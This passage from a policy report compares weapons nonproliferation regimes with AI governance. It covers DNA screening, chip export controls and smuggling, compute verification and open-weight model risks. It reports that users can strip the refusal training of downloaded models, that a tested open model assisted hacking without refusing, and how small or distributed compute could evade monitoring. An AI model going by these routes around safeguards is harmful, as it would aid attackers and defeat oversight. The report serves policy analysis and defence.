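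This helps explain why part of the industry has asked for regulation. The DNA makers Twist and Ginkgo have endorsed American screening bills. In June 2026, leaders of DNA manufacturers and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The signatories have interests of their own. Established DNA companies already pay for screening, so a law would cost them less than their rivals. AI companies would gain a safeguard against misuse of their models without having to operate it themselves.

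Mehta and Hopkins therefore warn that a mandate could entrench large suppliers. To counter this, they propose clear public standards and a competitive market in outside screening services, so that a small company could buy screening instead of building its own system. Free tools such as those from IBBIS should also help, though someone still has to decide what to do when the software flags an order.

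A RAND Europe study cited by Peresson and Stadler compared mandatory and voluntary screening for the European Union over ten years. It valued the benefit of mandatory screening at €4.6 billion a year, against €193 million for voluntary measures, and estimated that a mandate would avoid about €6 in losses for each euro spent. These estimates depend heavily on the assumed likelihood and cost of a catastrophe, and nobody can measure either with much confidence. The case for a mandate does not depend on the exact figures, however, because voluntary screening leaves out the companies least willing to pay for it.

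### What an international minimum would change

A common minimum standard would require every company, wherever it is based, to check its customers and screen its orders. Careful companies would no longer lose business to foreign competitors that avoid the cost of screening, and a buyer refused by one company would have fewer others to try. Governments would not have to agree on every technical detail, because they could refer to the ISO standard and update their own lists.

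The United States could achieve part of this alone. It accounts for an estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the world's purchases of synthetic DNA, and foreign suppliers want access to that market. Mehta and Hopkins calculate that American requirements could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders. AEI's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* notes that the Cotton bill would cover every supplier that sells to American customers. A supplier might then screen all its orders, since one procedure is simpler than two, or only the American ones. NTI also wants the law to cover American suppliers' sales to foreign customers. Neither approach would reach a foreign company that sells only in its own region.

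For those companies, a government in the region would have to act. It could do so without a new treaty, since Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention already requires members to prevent private persons from acquiring biological weapons and is broad enough to cover DNA sales. But members have never agreed that it requires screening, and such a general duty would leave each government to decide how much checking is enough. A useful minimum standard would have to specify the checks and provide for someone to test whether companies perform them. The American policy assigns NIST to test both the screening systems and the suppliers. Poorer countries might need help to do the same, or could accept test results from abroad.

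## AI chips and data centres: is there a material to control?

DNA companies can act as gatekeepers because their customers need a physical product. Developers of large AI models also need physical products, in their case thousands of specialised chips that supply processing power, or compute. Governments could treat these chips much as they treat dangerous chemicals, by licensing exports, making owners declare what they hold and sending inspectors to check. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual reasons for thinking this could work: large training runs use so much electricity that outsiders can detect them, governments can keep chips from particular buyers, and engineers can count the operations a chip performs.

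### Why training takes so many chips

Training repeatedly makes small adjustments to a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds, as the model processes text and other data. Engineers measure the computation this takes in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

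Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and about twice as many on less precise 8-bit numbers. It spends much of its time waiting for data, though, and at half its 8-bit speed a single H100 would take about 320 years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. Finishing in three months would take about 1,300 H100s, which would have cost roughly $40 million in 2025, not counting the building or the electricity.

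That is not far above the $30 million that Aum Shinrikyo's sarin factory reportedly cost, so a very rich group might afford it. But the result would not be a frontier model. Ansari reports that the compute used to train leading systems has doubled about every six months, and a run ten times larger would need 13,000 chips and $400 million. Price is a barrier to training a frontier model for nearly all violent groups, with or without chip controls.

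### Few factories, large buildings

Fewer than 20 facilities fabricate the most advanced AI chips, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024). The leading manufacturer is TSMC in Taiwan, and the most advanced production depends on lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML. Regulators of the chemical industry have never had such a narrow supply chain to monitor. With the cooperation of a few companies and their host countries, governments could count new chips as they left the factory.

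Chips are also easier to count than bacteria because they do not multiply. But they last for years, so a diverted chip can help train one model after another, while a diverted chemical can be used only once. Nobody can tell an owner's purpose from the chip itself, because the same hardware can train a chatbot or simulate the climate.

The size of a data centre largely determines whether outsiders can find it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that sites with more than 100,000 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, are hard to hide because of their size and power use, and that intelligence services can probably find sites with around 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think that sites with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. Electricity records help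 less with small projects. Ansari notes that training BLOOM, an earlier language model, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, a steady load of only 150 kilowatts. Power data alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, and no published study measures how often such monitoring would raise a false alarm.

The world has tens of thousands of data centres, and few of them hold AI chips. Developers are also getting better at distributed training, in which several sites work on one model, so a large project may not need a large building. For these reasons, Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking the chips from the factory onwards instead of searching for secret data centres.

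### Export licences in late 2026

Export licensing, which comes with some customer checks, is the only control resembling those in the chemical and biological weapons regimes that is firmly in force in late 2026. Chip registers, compulsory location checks and international inspections of data centres are still proposals.

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but it relaxed its policy on some of them in January 2026. The Commerce Department's export bureau, BIS, began reviewing licence applications for chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists the conditions, which include independent testing in the United States, checks on customers and safeguards against unauthorised remote use.

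Chinese companies could also use American chips without bringing them into China. Some bought them through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. In May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that exporters need a licence to supply any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the company is located. The requirement dated from November 2023, but exporters had asked whether it still applied. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* adds that data centres that had received chips without a valid licence did not have to stop using them.

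Other Chinese companies rented chips in foreign data centres. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 now covers this. It is meant to stop companies from using remote computing to get around the existing restrictions, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). An exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that gives Chinese-headquartered companies more than a set amount of compute. The limit is about 758 H100s, converted from the export-law units in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Linked data centres count as one. The rule also requires licences for most sales to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, because buyers there might pass the chips on. Data centres that already exceed the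 limit have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.

All these rules are meant to slow China's AI development and would affect a violent private group mostly by accident. The remote-access rule depends on where a customer has its headquarters, so a front company registered in Germany would pass. A group that bought chips in the United States and used them there would not need an export licence, just as Aum's front companies needed none in Japan.

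### What the smuggling cases show

American export law has not stopped a large illegal trade, if the charges in recent cases are true. In October 2026 prosecutors charged Greg Lui, the owner of a Californian technology company, with smuggling more than $300 million worth of AI servers to China. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) describes false paperwork and shipments through third countries. At 2025 prices, $300 million would buy roughly 9,600 H100s, but the servers probably contained fewer chips because they also include other costly parts.

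In the largest case, prosecutors in March 2026 charged three people linked to the American server maker Super Micro Computer over servers worth at least $2.5 billion. *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist* (Choudhury, 2026) reports that they are accused of using fake equipment to deceive an American inspector. In August, prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people, including a senior manager at Nvidia, in a case involving 130 servers with some of Nvidia's most advanced chips (*Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China*, China Economic Review, 2026).

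Such cases are hard to turn into an estimate of the whole trade. Faisal (2026), in *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China*, counts four American cases from November 2025 to October 2026, with eleven people charged and two guilty pleas. The $974 million cannot include the Super Micro case, which is more than twice as large on its own. The figures also depend on how hard investigators look, as do counts of chemical and biological plots.

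The figures for purchases through subsidiaries are even less reliable. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China* repeats one unnamed source's estimate of hundreds of thousands of chips. Some of those buyers may have believed they were acting legally, so this is not an estimate of smuggling. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) reports that a CBS News investigation found Chinese-owned companies in the United States had bought chips and then leased or sold some to firms in Southeast Asia.

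The alleged smugglers are private individuals, and the threat of prison evidently does not deter everyone when the profits are this large. In Faisal's four cases, front companies bought the chips legally from American suppliers, and middlemen diverted them later. Trafficking in chemical weapons ingredients worked much the same way. But none of the chip cases involved a terrorist group as the buyer. They show that a customer with hundreds of millions of dollars can get restricted chips, but a small group would have much less to offer a smuggler.

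### Registers and location checks

A chip register would record who owns each chip and where it is. Scher and Thiergart think governments could set one up in less than a year, since it needs little new technology. Owners would report their chips, and inspectors would visit to check that a random sample was there. Finding the millions of chips that companies sold before anyone kept a central record would be much harder.

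The most detailed proposal is the 2025 draft agreement by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans. Each government would have 120 days to register every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, with serial numbers where available. Governments would then update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before anyone moved chips. Smaller groups could stay off the register, and governments would only have to make "reasonable efforts" to notice if someone was combining them. A patient buyer could therefore collect chips in small lots, much as a front company can spread chemical orders among several suppliers.

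Location checks are meant to detect chips that have been moved from their approved site. In one method, a chip answers signals from servers in known places. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. The chip identifies itself with a secret digital key, so anyone who extracts the key can make another device answer in its place. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that chips secure enough to resist a capable state were at least two years away.

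The Chip Security Act, still a bill before the US Congress in November 2026, proposes a simpler version. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia staff had told him privately that the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed this.

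Under the text that a House committee passed in March 2026, the Commerce Department would have up to a year to require a security mechanism on exported chips. It could choose periodic audits at the buyer's site instead of location signals. Rehman (2026), a blogger who disclaims legal expertise, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that owners could move or hide equipment before an audit they knew was coming. The allegation of fake equipment in the Super Micro case makes this a serious concern. The bill also covers only chips in foreign countries, so it would not help locate chips that a group bought and kept in the United States.

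Congress may pass the bill as part of the annual defence act, along with two other measures on chip exports. China has denounced all three as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The dispute matters for any future treaty because a worldwide register would need the cooperation of China, the country these controls are meant to restrain.

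### Inspecting data centres and checking cloud customers

The draft agreement would require anyone with more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, to keep them in a declared facility open to inspectors. Scher and Thiergart describe how inspections could work with existing technology. Inspectors would count the chips and install cameras to make sure none left the building. This resembles the OPCW's work at chemical plants, but a chip that stays in place can still be used for forbidden training. Inspectors would therefore also need to know what the chips were doing, which is technically harder and could expose company secrets.

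No country has a system like this. In 2023 an American executive order required operators to report clusters above a threshold equal to about 100,000 H100s, and cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers. A new administration revoked it in January 2025. The EU applies its threshold to models rather than data centres, and relies on developers to report their own compute. Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and Britain all lack an independent technical way to check such figures.

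Cloud companies are the closest equivalent to the DNA suppliers. They rent out chips by the hour and already record which chips each customer uses and for how long. Before renting out a large amount of compute, a company could ask who owns the customer and what the work is for. Unlike a chemical supplier, it keeps control of what it supplies, so it can cut off a suspicious customer partway through a job.

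Software can recognise AI training from its use of power, networks and processors. It was 95 per cent accurate in one set of tests, but Ansari notes that nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. A customer can also divide a job among several cloud companies, so each sees only a small part. Under one proposal, each company would add up a customer's chip-hours, without reading any code or data, and raise a warning as the total approached a legal limit. The companies would have to combine their totals to catch a divided job, but some may be in countries that require no checks.

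### How far could 16 chips go?

The draft agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. It would also ban further training above 10²³ FLOP for models that already existed when it took effect. Any run above 10²² FLOP would need approval and monitoring. Undeclared sites would be limited to 16 chips, and a cluster of that size cost about $500,000 in 2025.

Together, 16 H100s can perform 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. With 8-bit numbers they are twice as fast, but if they are busy only half the time, the effective speed is again 1.58 × 10¹⁶. Dividing each limit by this speed gives:

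- 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP
- 73 days to reach 10²³ FLOP
- two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues use the same assumptions and call them realistic but optimistic. With 16-bit numbers, each run would take twice as long. Even at the faster speed, the cluster would need six years to match the training of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the frontier when it came out in late 2024.

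A group could therefore pass the monitoring limit in about a week without owning enough chips to declare. This would break the agreement, but someone would have to detect it. The ban at 10²⁴ FLOP is better protected, because few groups would run expensive hardware for two years for a model that was already out of date. Ten such clusters working together could finish in about 73 days for $5 million, if linking them did not reduce efficiency. The draft treats linked clusters as one, so this would also be illegal, but inspectors would have to find ten small sites instead of one large one.

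These times are falling because researchers keep finding training methods that reach the same level of capability with less compute. The table shows how long 16 H100s would take to match what 10²⁴ FLOP can achieve today. One column assumes that the compute needed halves each year, and the other that it falls to a third each year, the historical rate that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues cite.

| Years from now | FLOP needed, if it halves each year | Days on 16 H100s, if it halves | Days on 16 H100s, if it falls to a third |
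|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 731 | 731 |
| 1 | 5 × 10²³ | 366 | 244 |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10²³ | 183 | 81 |
| 3 | 1.25 × 10²³ | 91 | 27 |
| 4 | 6.25 × 10²² | 46 | 9 |
| 5 | 3.1 × 10²² | 23 | 3 |

If the requirement halves each year, it drops below the monitoring limit after about six and a half years, or a little over four at the faster rate. From then on, anyone could train such a model without telling the authorities. The CWC's limits do not weaken in this way, because the lethal dose of sarin stays the same.

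The small group would still be behind the leading companies, which benefit from the same improvements, but a model's usefulness to an attacker depends on what it can do, not on its rank. The draft tries to slow the decline by restricting research into better training methods, and it lets a technical body lower the limits. The draft warns that if the trend continued anyway, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and it expresses doubt that governments could or should monitor them.

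### A study of states, applied to small groups

Scher and Thiergart designed their verification methods for the United States and China to check on each other. They assume that a cheating state might spend billions of dollars on its secret project and billions more on hiding it, and they leave less capable adversaries to future work.

In some ways a small group should be easier to control than a state. It cannot build a secret chip factory, and it would struggle to extract a well-protected key from a chip. Location checks that would not stop a state might be enough to stop a small group. Ansari distinguishes between companies, other private groups and states as adversaries, and argues that governance hardware needs only to reveal tampering reliably, not to make it impossible. A government also has far more power over a group on its own territory than over another state, because it can search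 buildings, question technicians and require dealers to hand over sales records.

But the methods were designed to detect large projects, and a small group's main advantage in avoiding detection is that it is small. A state that wants a frontier model needs thousands of chips, which leave traces in factory records and electricity use, while sixteen chips fit in a couple of servers in an ordinary office. Detecting state projects would not show that the same system could find a group with sixteen chips, and lowering the thresholds far enough to include it would also include many harmless owners. For groups this small, tips from suppliers and ordinary police work would probably matter more than international inspections.

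### Using a model that someone else has trained

Chip controls work best against a private group that wants to train a frontier model from scratch, but few groups would need to do that. A group can pay for access to a model that runs on a company's chips, and then only the company's own checks can stop misuse. It can also steal a model's weights, perhaps with an insider's help, or download weights that a developer has released.

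Running a model takes far less hardware than training it. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory. A model with 600 billion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about 600 gigabytes, so it would fit on a cluster too small to require declaration.

By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and had released the weights of many of them. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues conclude that governments cannot feasibly stop people from using those models, so their draft agreement limits only large-scale further training. Smaller changes would need no approval. A group could spend a week retraining a downloaded model on 16 undeclared chips and stay within every compute limit in the agreement.

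## Open-weight models: controlling what can be copied

Of everything that governments might try to control in AI, published model weights are the least like a chemical. Chemical suppliers can refuse an order, and cloud companies can cut off a suspicious customer partway through a job, but a developer that has published a model's weights can do neither. The weights are a file that every recipient can copy perfectly at almost no cost.

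### What a download gives the user

Anyone who has the weights and suitable hardware can run the model with free software. Kimi K3, a large model from the Chinese company Moonshot, takes up 1.4 terabytes according to Forkast, so it fits on an external hard drive. Running it is harder, because the file is slightly larger than the combined memory of 16 H100 chips. But many capable models are smaller. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes Beam, a model with 501 billion weights. Users without chips can rent them.

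The user can also change the model and pass it on, and a criminal would ignore any licence restrictions. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3's licence permits both, and that its commercial conditions do not apply to a user who keeps the model in-house.

A company that runs a model on its own servers adds other safeguards. Separate programs screen requests and answers, staff investigate suspicious accounts, and the company can fix a weakness for every user at once. In September 2026, for example, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used its Claude models "in ways that could support biological weapons development" (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*). If the scientists had run a downloaded model on their own computers, its developer would not have known how they were using it.

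The file comes with none of these safeguards, only the model's training to refuse harmful requests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) says users can often easily reverse that training once they have the weights. Refusals may be weak even before anyone tampers with them. British and American government testers found that Kimi K3 helped with offensive hacking without refusing, according to The Decoder. Reflection AI put more effort into refusals and reports that Beam refuses or redirects about 89 per cent of harmful requests, but that figure is for the model as released, which users can retrain.

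Release is permanent for the same reason. A developer that discovers a dangerous ability in a released model can publish a safer version, but it can't make anyone delete the old one.

### How far open models trail the best closed ones

The best closed models remain ahead of the best open ones, usually by less than a year. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared models on hacking tasks in mid-2026. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, collects similar measurements in *Open-weight models*.

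| Date of measurement | Ability measured | How far open models trailed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 (Epoch AI) | General | About 3 months |
| May 2026 (Epoch AI) | General | 4 months |
| Mid-2026 (AISI) | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| October 2026 (Epoch AI) | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months in hacking for most of 2025, so by its tests open models were catching up. Its figures and Epoch AI's come from different tests, so the table does not show that the gap widened again by October. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months on tests with private ones. Some developers may have trained their models on material that resembles the public questions.

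Even by the longest of these estimates, governments have little time. AISI describes the gap as a preparation period in which defenders with access to the best closed models can fix weaknesses before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. International agreements take much longer. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have spent four years discussing whether to study verification again.

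### A laboratory trial with novices

The best evidence on whether AI helps unskilled people with laboratory work comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial in Massachusetts. The trial gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in summer 2025. Half could use the internet but no AI. The others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. Nobody taught the participants any laboratory technique. They worked on five tasks that together resemble the production of a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus common in gene therapy.

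Four of the 77 participants with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three central tasks, the study's main measure, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). People with AI succeeded more often at growing human cells (69 per cent against 55 per cent), but this difference could be due to chance. They also tended to get further through each procedure before failing. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6 times. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

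The results surprised forecasters. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey of 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and people with strong forecasting records, who had expected 27 per cent of the AI group and 12 per cent of the others to finish the central tasks.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers calculated that it had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The artificial setting also made the work easier. Participants were given a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, and they did not have to combine the separate tasks into one project or hide what they were doing, as a violent group would. On the other hand, the models tested are now well over a year old, and a committed group would not stop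 after eight weeks.

### Does AI weaken the skill barrier?

Aum Shinrikyo's biologists failed largely because they lacked skills that people learn only through practice. If the trial's participants failed for the same reason, better models might not help much. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, doubt that this is the whole explanation. They reread the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models, focusing on a task that required choosing the right pieces of DNA at a computer before assembling them by hand.

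The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as making the right choice, and only 12 of them succeeded in the laboratory, so a lack of manual skill looked like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had ordered several pieces and then used the wrong ones, often after bad advice from a model. Only 29 had used the right pieces and method, so the success rate for the manual work may have been as high as 41 per cent. Those 29 were perhaps the most capable participants, and others might have done worse even with good advice. Still, Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, and bad advice is a much less durable obstacle than a lack of manual skill.

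AI clearly helps with work done entirely at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI outperformed novices with only the internet, and on some tasks outperformed experts. A review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), reports that the novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it. *ABC-Bench* (2026) reports that AI agents matched or exceeded experts on tasks that combine biology and software. One model also wrote instructions that a laboratory robot used to join pieces of DNA. Robots could replace some manual skill, though a group would need to obtain one.

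Open models also have much of this knowledge. Reflection AI gave 13 of them a test on practical laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens. They scored between 48 and 61 per cent, when 31 per cent would have been enough to beat the median expert. Reflection AI judged Beam's effect on the risk of biological weapons to be limited, partly by comparing Beam with open models already available. This comparison is reasonable for a single release, but if every developer uses it, each new model raises the baseline for judging the next, and the total risk can grow even if no developer judges its own contribution to be large.

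Researchers also disagree about which skills an attacker needs. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that people can learn basic techniques in weeks but take years to learn to diagnose an unfamiliar failure, and that the simplest routes to harm require only the basics. Aum's record suggests otherwise, at least for the routes it tried. Seiichi Endo had laboratory training but failed because he could not diagnose what went wrong.

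An AI model might have given Endo the outside advice that his leaders thought too risky to seek. A model on a private computer can give anyone a second opinion without involving an outsider who might call the police. The advice would be useful even if it were worse than a good specialist's.

One sceptic, James Lewis, argues in a commentary for CEPA, a Washington think tank, that biological weapons are easy to make but hard to use, and that AI does not change the difficulty or the reasons against using them. His first point does not fit Aum's experience, and he overlooks the 2001 anthrax letters. His second point is stronger, because the effects of a biological weapon are hard to predict or control, and better advice from AI would not give most violent groups a reason to want one.

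AI has probably lowered the skill barrier for planning and design more than for laboratory work. By late 2026 the best open models have generally overtaken the closed ones that the trial's participants used, so its modest results are better read as a minimum for what a downloaded model can offer. Nobody has published a comparable trial with current models. There is even less evidence about terrorists in particular. According to CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal of West Point's counterterrorism centre, there appear to be no plans to measure systematically how leading models respond to users who want help with an act of terrorism.

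### Cyberattacks need no laboratory

A hacker works entirely at a computer, where AI gives the most help, and needs no restricted materials. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but not yet sent them to users, so users were still vulnerable.

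AISI tested an earlier version, GLM-5.2, on a simulated company network that a human expert would need about 20 hours to break into completely. GLM-5.2 got as far as a leading closed model released less than seven months before it, but stalled well short of the end. The simulation lacked the alarms and active defenders of a well-protected company. CAISI, the American government's counterpart to AISI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model for hacking when it was released, but was significantly weaker than the best closed American models.

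In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its Claude Code tool to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, and to demand ransoms. Claude is a closed model, and its safeguards did not prevent these crimes, but hosting it allowed Anthropic to find the activity in its own records and ban the accounts. Nobody keeps such records for downloaded models, so a shortage of documented crimes with open models would be weak evidence that criminals avoid them.

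### The decision to release

A developer has the most control over a model just before publishing its weights. It can keep the model on its own servers, test it with outside experts, or delay release until defenders have had time to prepare. Only a few companies can train a model near the frontier, and governments know who they are, so a national law could bind them.

An international rule would need at least the United States and China, whose companies make most of the leading open models, and then any other country whose developers catch up. Neither government obviously wants to start. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing powerful models so far does not cover open ones. Lewis writes that an agreement without China would have limited value and that China seems to believe it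 can manage the risks without pausing development. In the short term, commercial interests may do more than diplomacy to limit open releases. NTI (2026) noted in the spring that Alibaba, a major Chinese developer, might be moving from open to closed releases to make more money.

A country outside such an agreement can undermine it far more than a country outside the Australia Group can undermine export controls. A chemical company in a non-member country has to supply each buyer separately, and every shipment gives customs officers a chance to intervene. But a single developer can make a capable model permanently available to everyone by publishing it. Publication also defeats controls on intangible transfers, which generally exempt information that is already public.

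Restraint by other developers would still give defenders more time. If the best open model came from a country whose companies were a year behind, defenders would have a year to prepare instead of a few months. This delay would be useful, but governments should not mistake it for a lasting ban.

### Removing dangerous material from training data

A developer can also try to publish a model that never learned the dangerous skill. Moonshot tried a version of this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026 and planned to publish the weights for by 4 November. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, then tested the model on exploiting flaws in real software.

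| Model | Tasks solved in Moonshot's test |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. But the model lost only about a sixth of its improvement over Kimi K3, and the released version is still far better at hacking than the model it replaced. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier 2026) states that the new model uses the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training. Removing data at that stage could not erase what the base already contained, which may be one reason the loss was small.

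The overlap between useful and dangerous knowledge is a harder problem. A model that is very good at finding and repairing faults in software will be fairly good at exploiting them. CTC Sentinel makes the same point about chemistry, where a model that can reason like an expert will also understand explosives. Removing knowledge from a model should work better for narrow facts that few honest users need, such as details about particular pathogens, than for a broad skill like programming. Even then, a user who has the missing material can train the model on it, which takes much less computing power than building a model from scratch.

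Moonshot's table also shows how easily one company's restraint loses its effect. By Moonshot's own figures, DeepSeek's model, which is also Chinese, is better at hacking, and anyone who wants that ability could use it instead. A Chinese law could bind both companies, but a single capable developer abroad could still publish a model trained on the full data. An agreement would therefore have to include every government with such a developer. Any government could easily check compliance by downloading an open model and testing it, but everyone else could download it at the same moment, so the tests would have to come before release.

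### Theft, copying and hosting sites

A closed model's weights stay under control only if nobody steals them. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists how companies can secure their weights, and how governments could encourage them to do so, among the problems that still need research. Employees are a particular concern, as they were in laboratories that held anthrax.

The size of the file helps defenders somewhat. Sending 1.4 terabytes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about three hours. If the company limits outgoing traffic from the machines that hold the weights to a thousandth of that speed, the same transfer takes more than four months. An insider who can plug in a hard drive avoids the limit, so companies also have to control physical access and require more than one person's approval to copy the file.

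International cooperation is easier on preventing theft of model weights than on restricting open release, because companies already want to protect their weights. But every country with a frontier developer would have to enforce good security, since a thief could steal and publish weights from the most careless company. Governments may also have mixed feelings about each other's security. Barnett and Scher describe a scenario in which rival states deter one another by threatening to sabotage AI projects. This would require security strong enough to keep out private groups but weak enough for foreign governments to monitor the projects.

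A competitor can also copy some of a model's abilities without access to its weights, by training another model on large numbers of its answers, a technique called distillation. Forkast reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable model. If the accusation is true, some of a closed model's abilities reached the public through an open one. Companies can look for customers who collect answers on this scale, but they cannot prosecute a foreign competitor whose government declines to help.

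Once a model has been published, controls can only target the websites that host it, such as Hugging Face, from which most people download open models. A site could remove a dangerous model or ask users to identify themselves. This would stop casual users and perhaps some impulsive criminals, but not anyone who knew where to find another copy. The model would remain available if even one country tolerated a public copy, and file-sharing networks don't need a central host at all. In March 2023, about a week after Meta began giving the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, somebody posted them online, and Meta never got the copies back.

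### Laboratory supplies and software repairs

A downloaded model cannot provide bacterial cultures, DNA or a working laboratory, so a private group would still have to buy or steal them. Controls on these purchases, such as screening DNA orders, can work even if governments fail to stop the spread of AI models.

These controls need the agreement of every country with significant suppliers, and a buyer can look for one that refuses. But a country that refuses only weakens the controls, because it has to supply each buyer separately, the goods usually have to cross a border, and the buyer's own government can punish possession. The old methods work tolerably well here because they are still controlling a physical material.

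Hacking has no equivalent stage at which someone must ship a physical product. Protection depends on repairing software quickly, and Epoch AI's Firefox experiment suggests that developers should shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it to users. A country can require its own hospitals and power companies to install fixes quickly without waiting for an international agreement.

### The case for open release

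Open models have substantial benefits, and AISI lists several in the same study that warns of their risks. A hospital can run one on its own computers without sending patients' data to a foreign company. The developer cannot withdraw the model or change it without notice. Some safety research, including part of AISI's own, requires access to the weights.

Open models are also often cheaper. AISI estimated that hacking tasks both models always solved cost $6.12 each with GLM-5.2 and $15.17 each with a comparable closed model. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, describes very large cost reductions once an open model can do a given job. Competition from open models limits what a few large companies can charge, and the models give countries without a frontier developer an alternative to depending on those companies.

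Defenders use open models too. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a security breach. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, says this is overstated because a criminal gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Papadatos is probably right about hospitals, though large software companies can react much faster.

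Countries that rely on open models could fairly compare a ban on releasing them to the export controls that developing countries have long resented. Governments accepted the limits in the chemical and biological weapons conventions partly in return for a promise of access to the technology for peaceful purposes. An AI agreement that restricted open models and offered nothing in exchange would mean asking most of the world to depend on a few American and Chinese companies.

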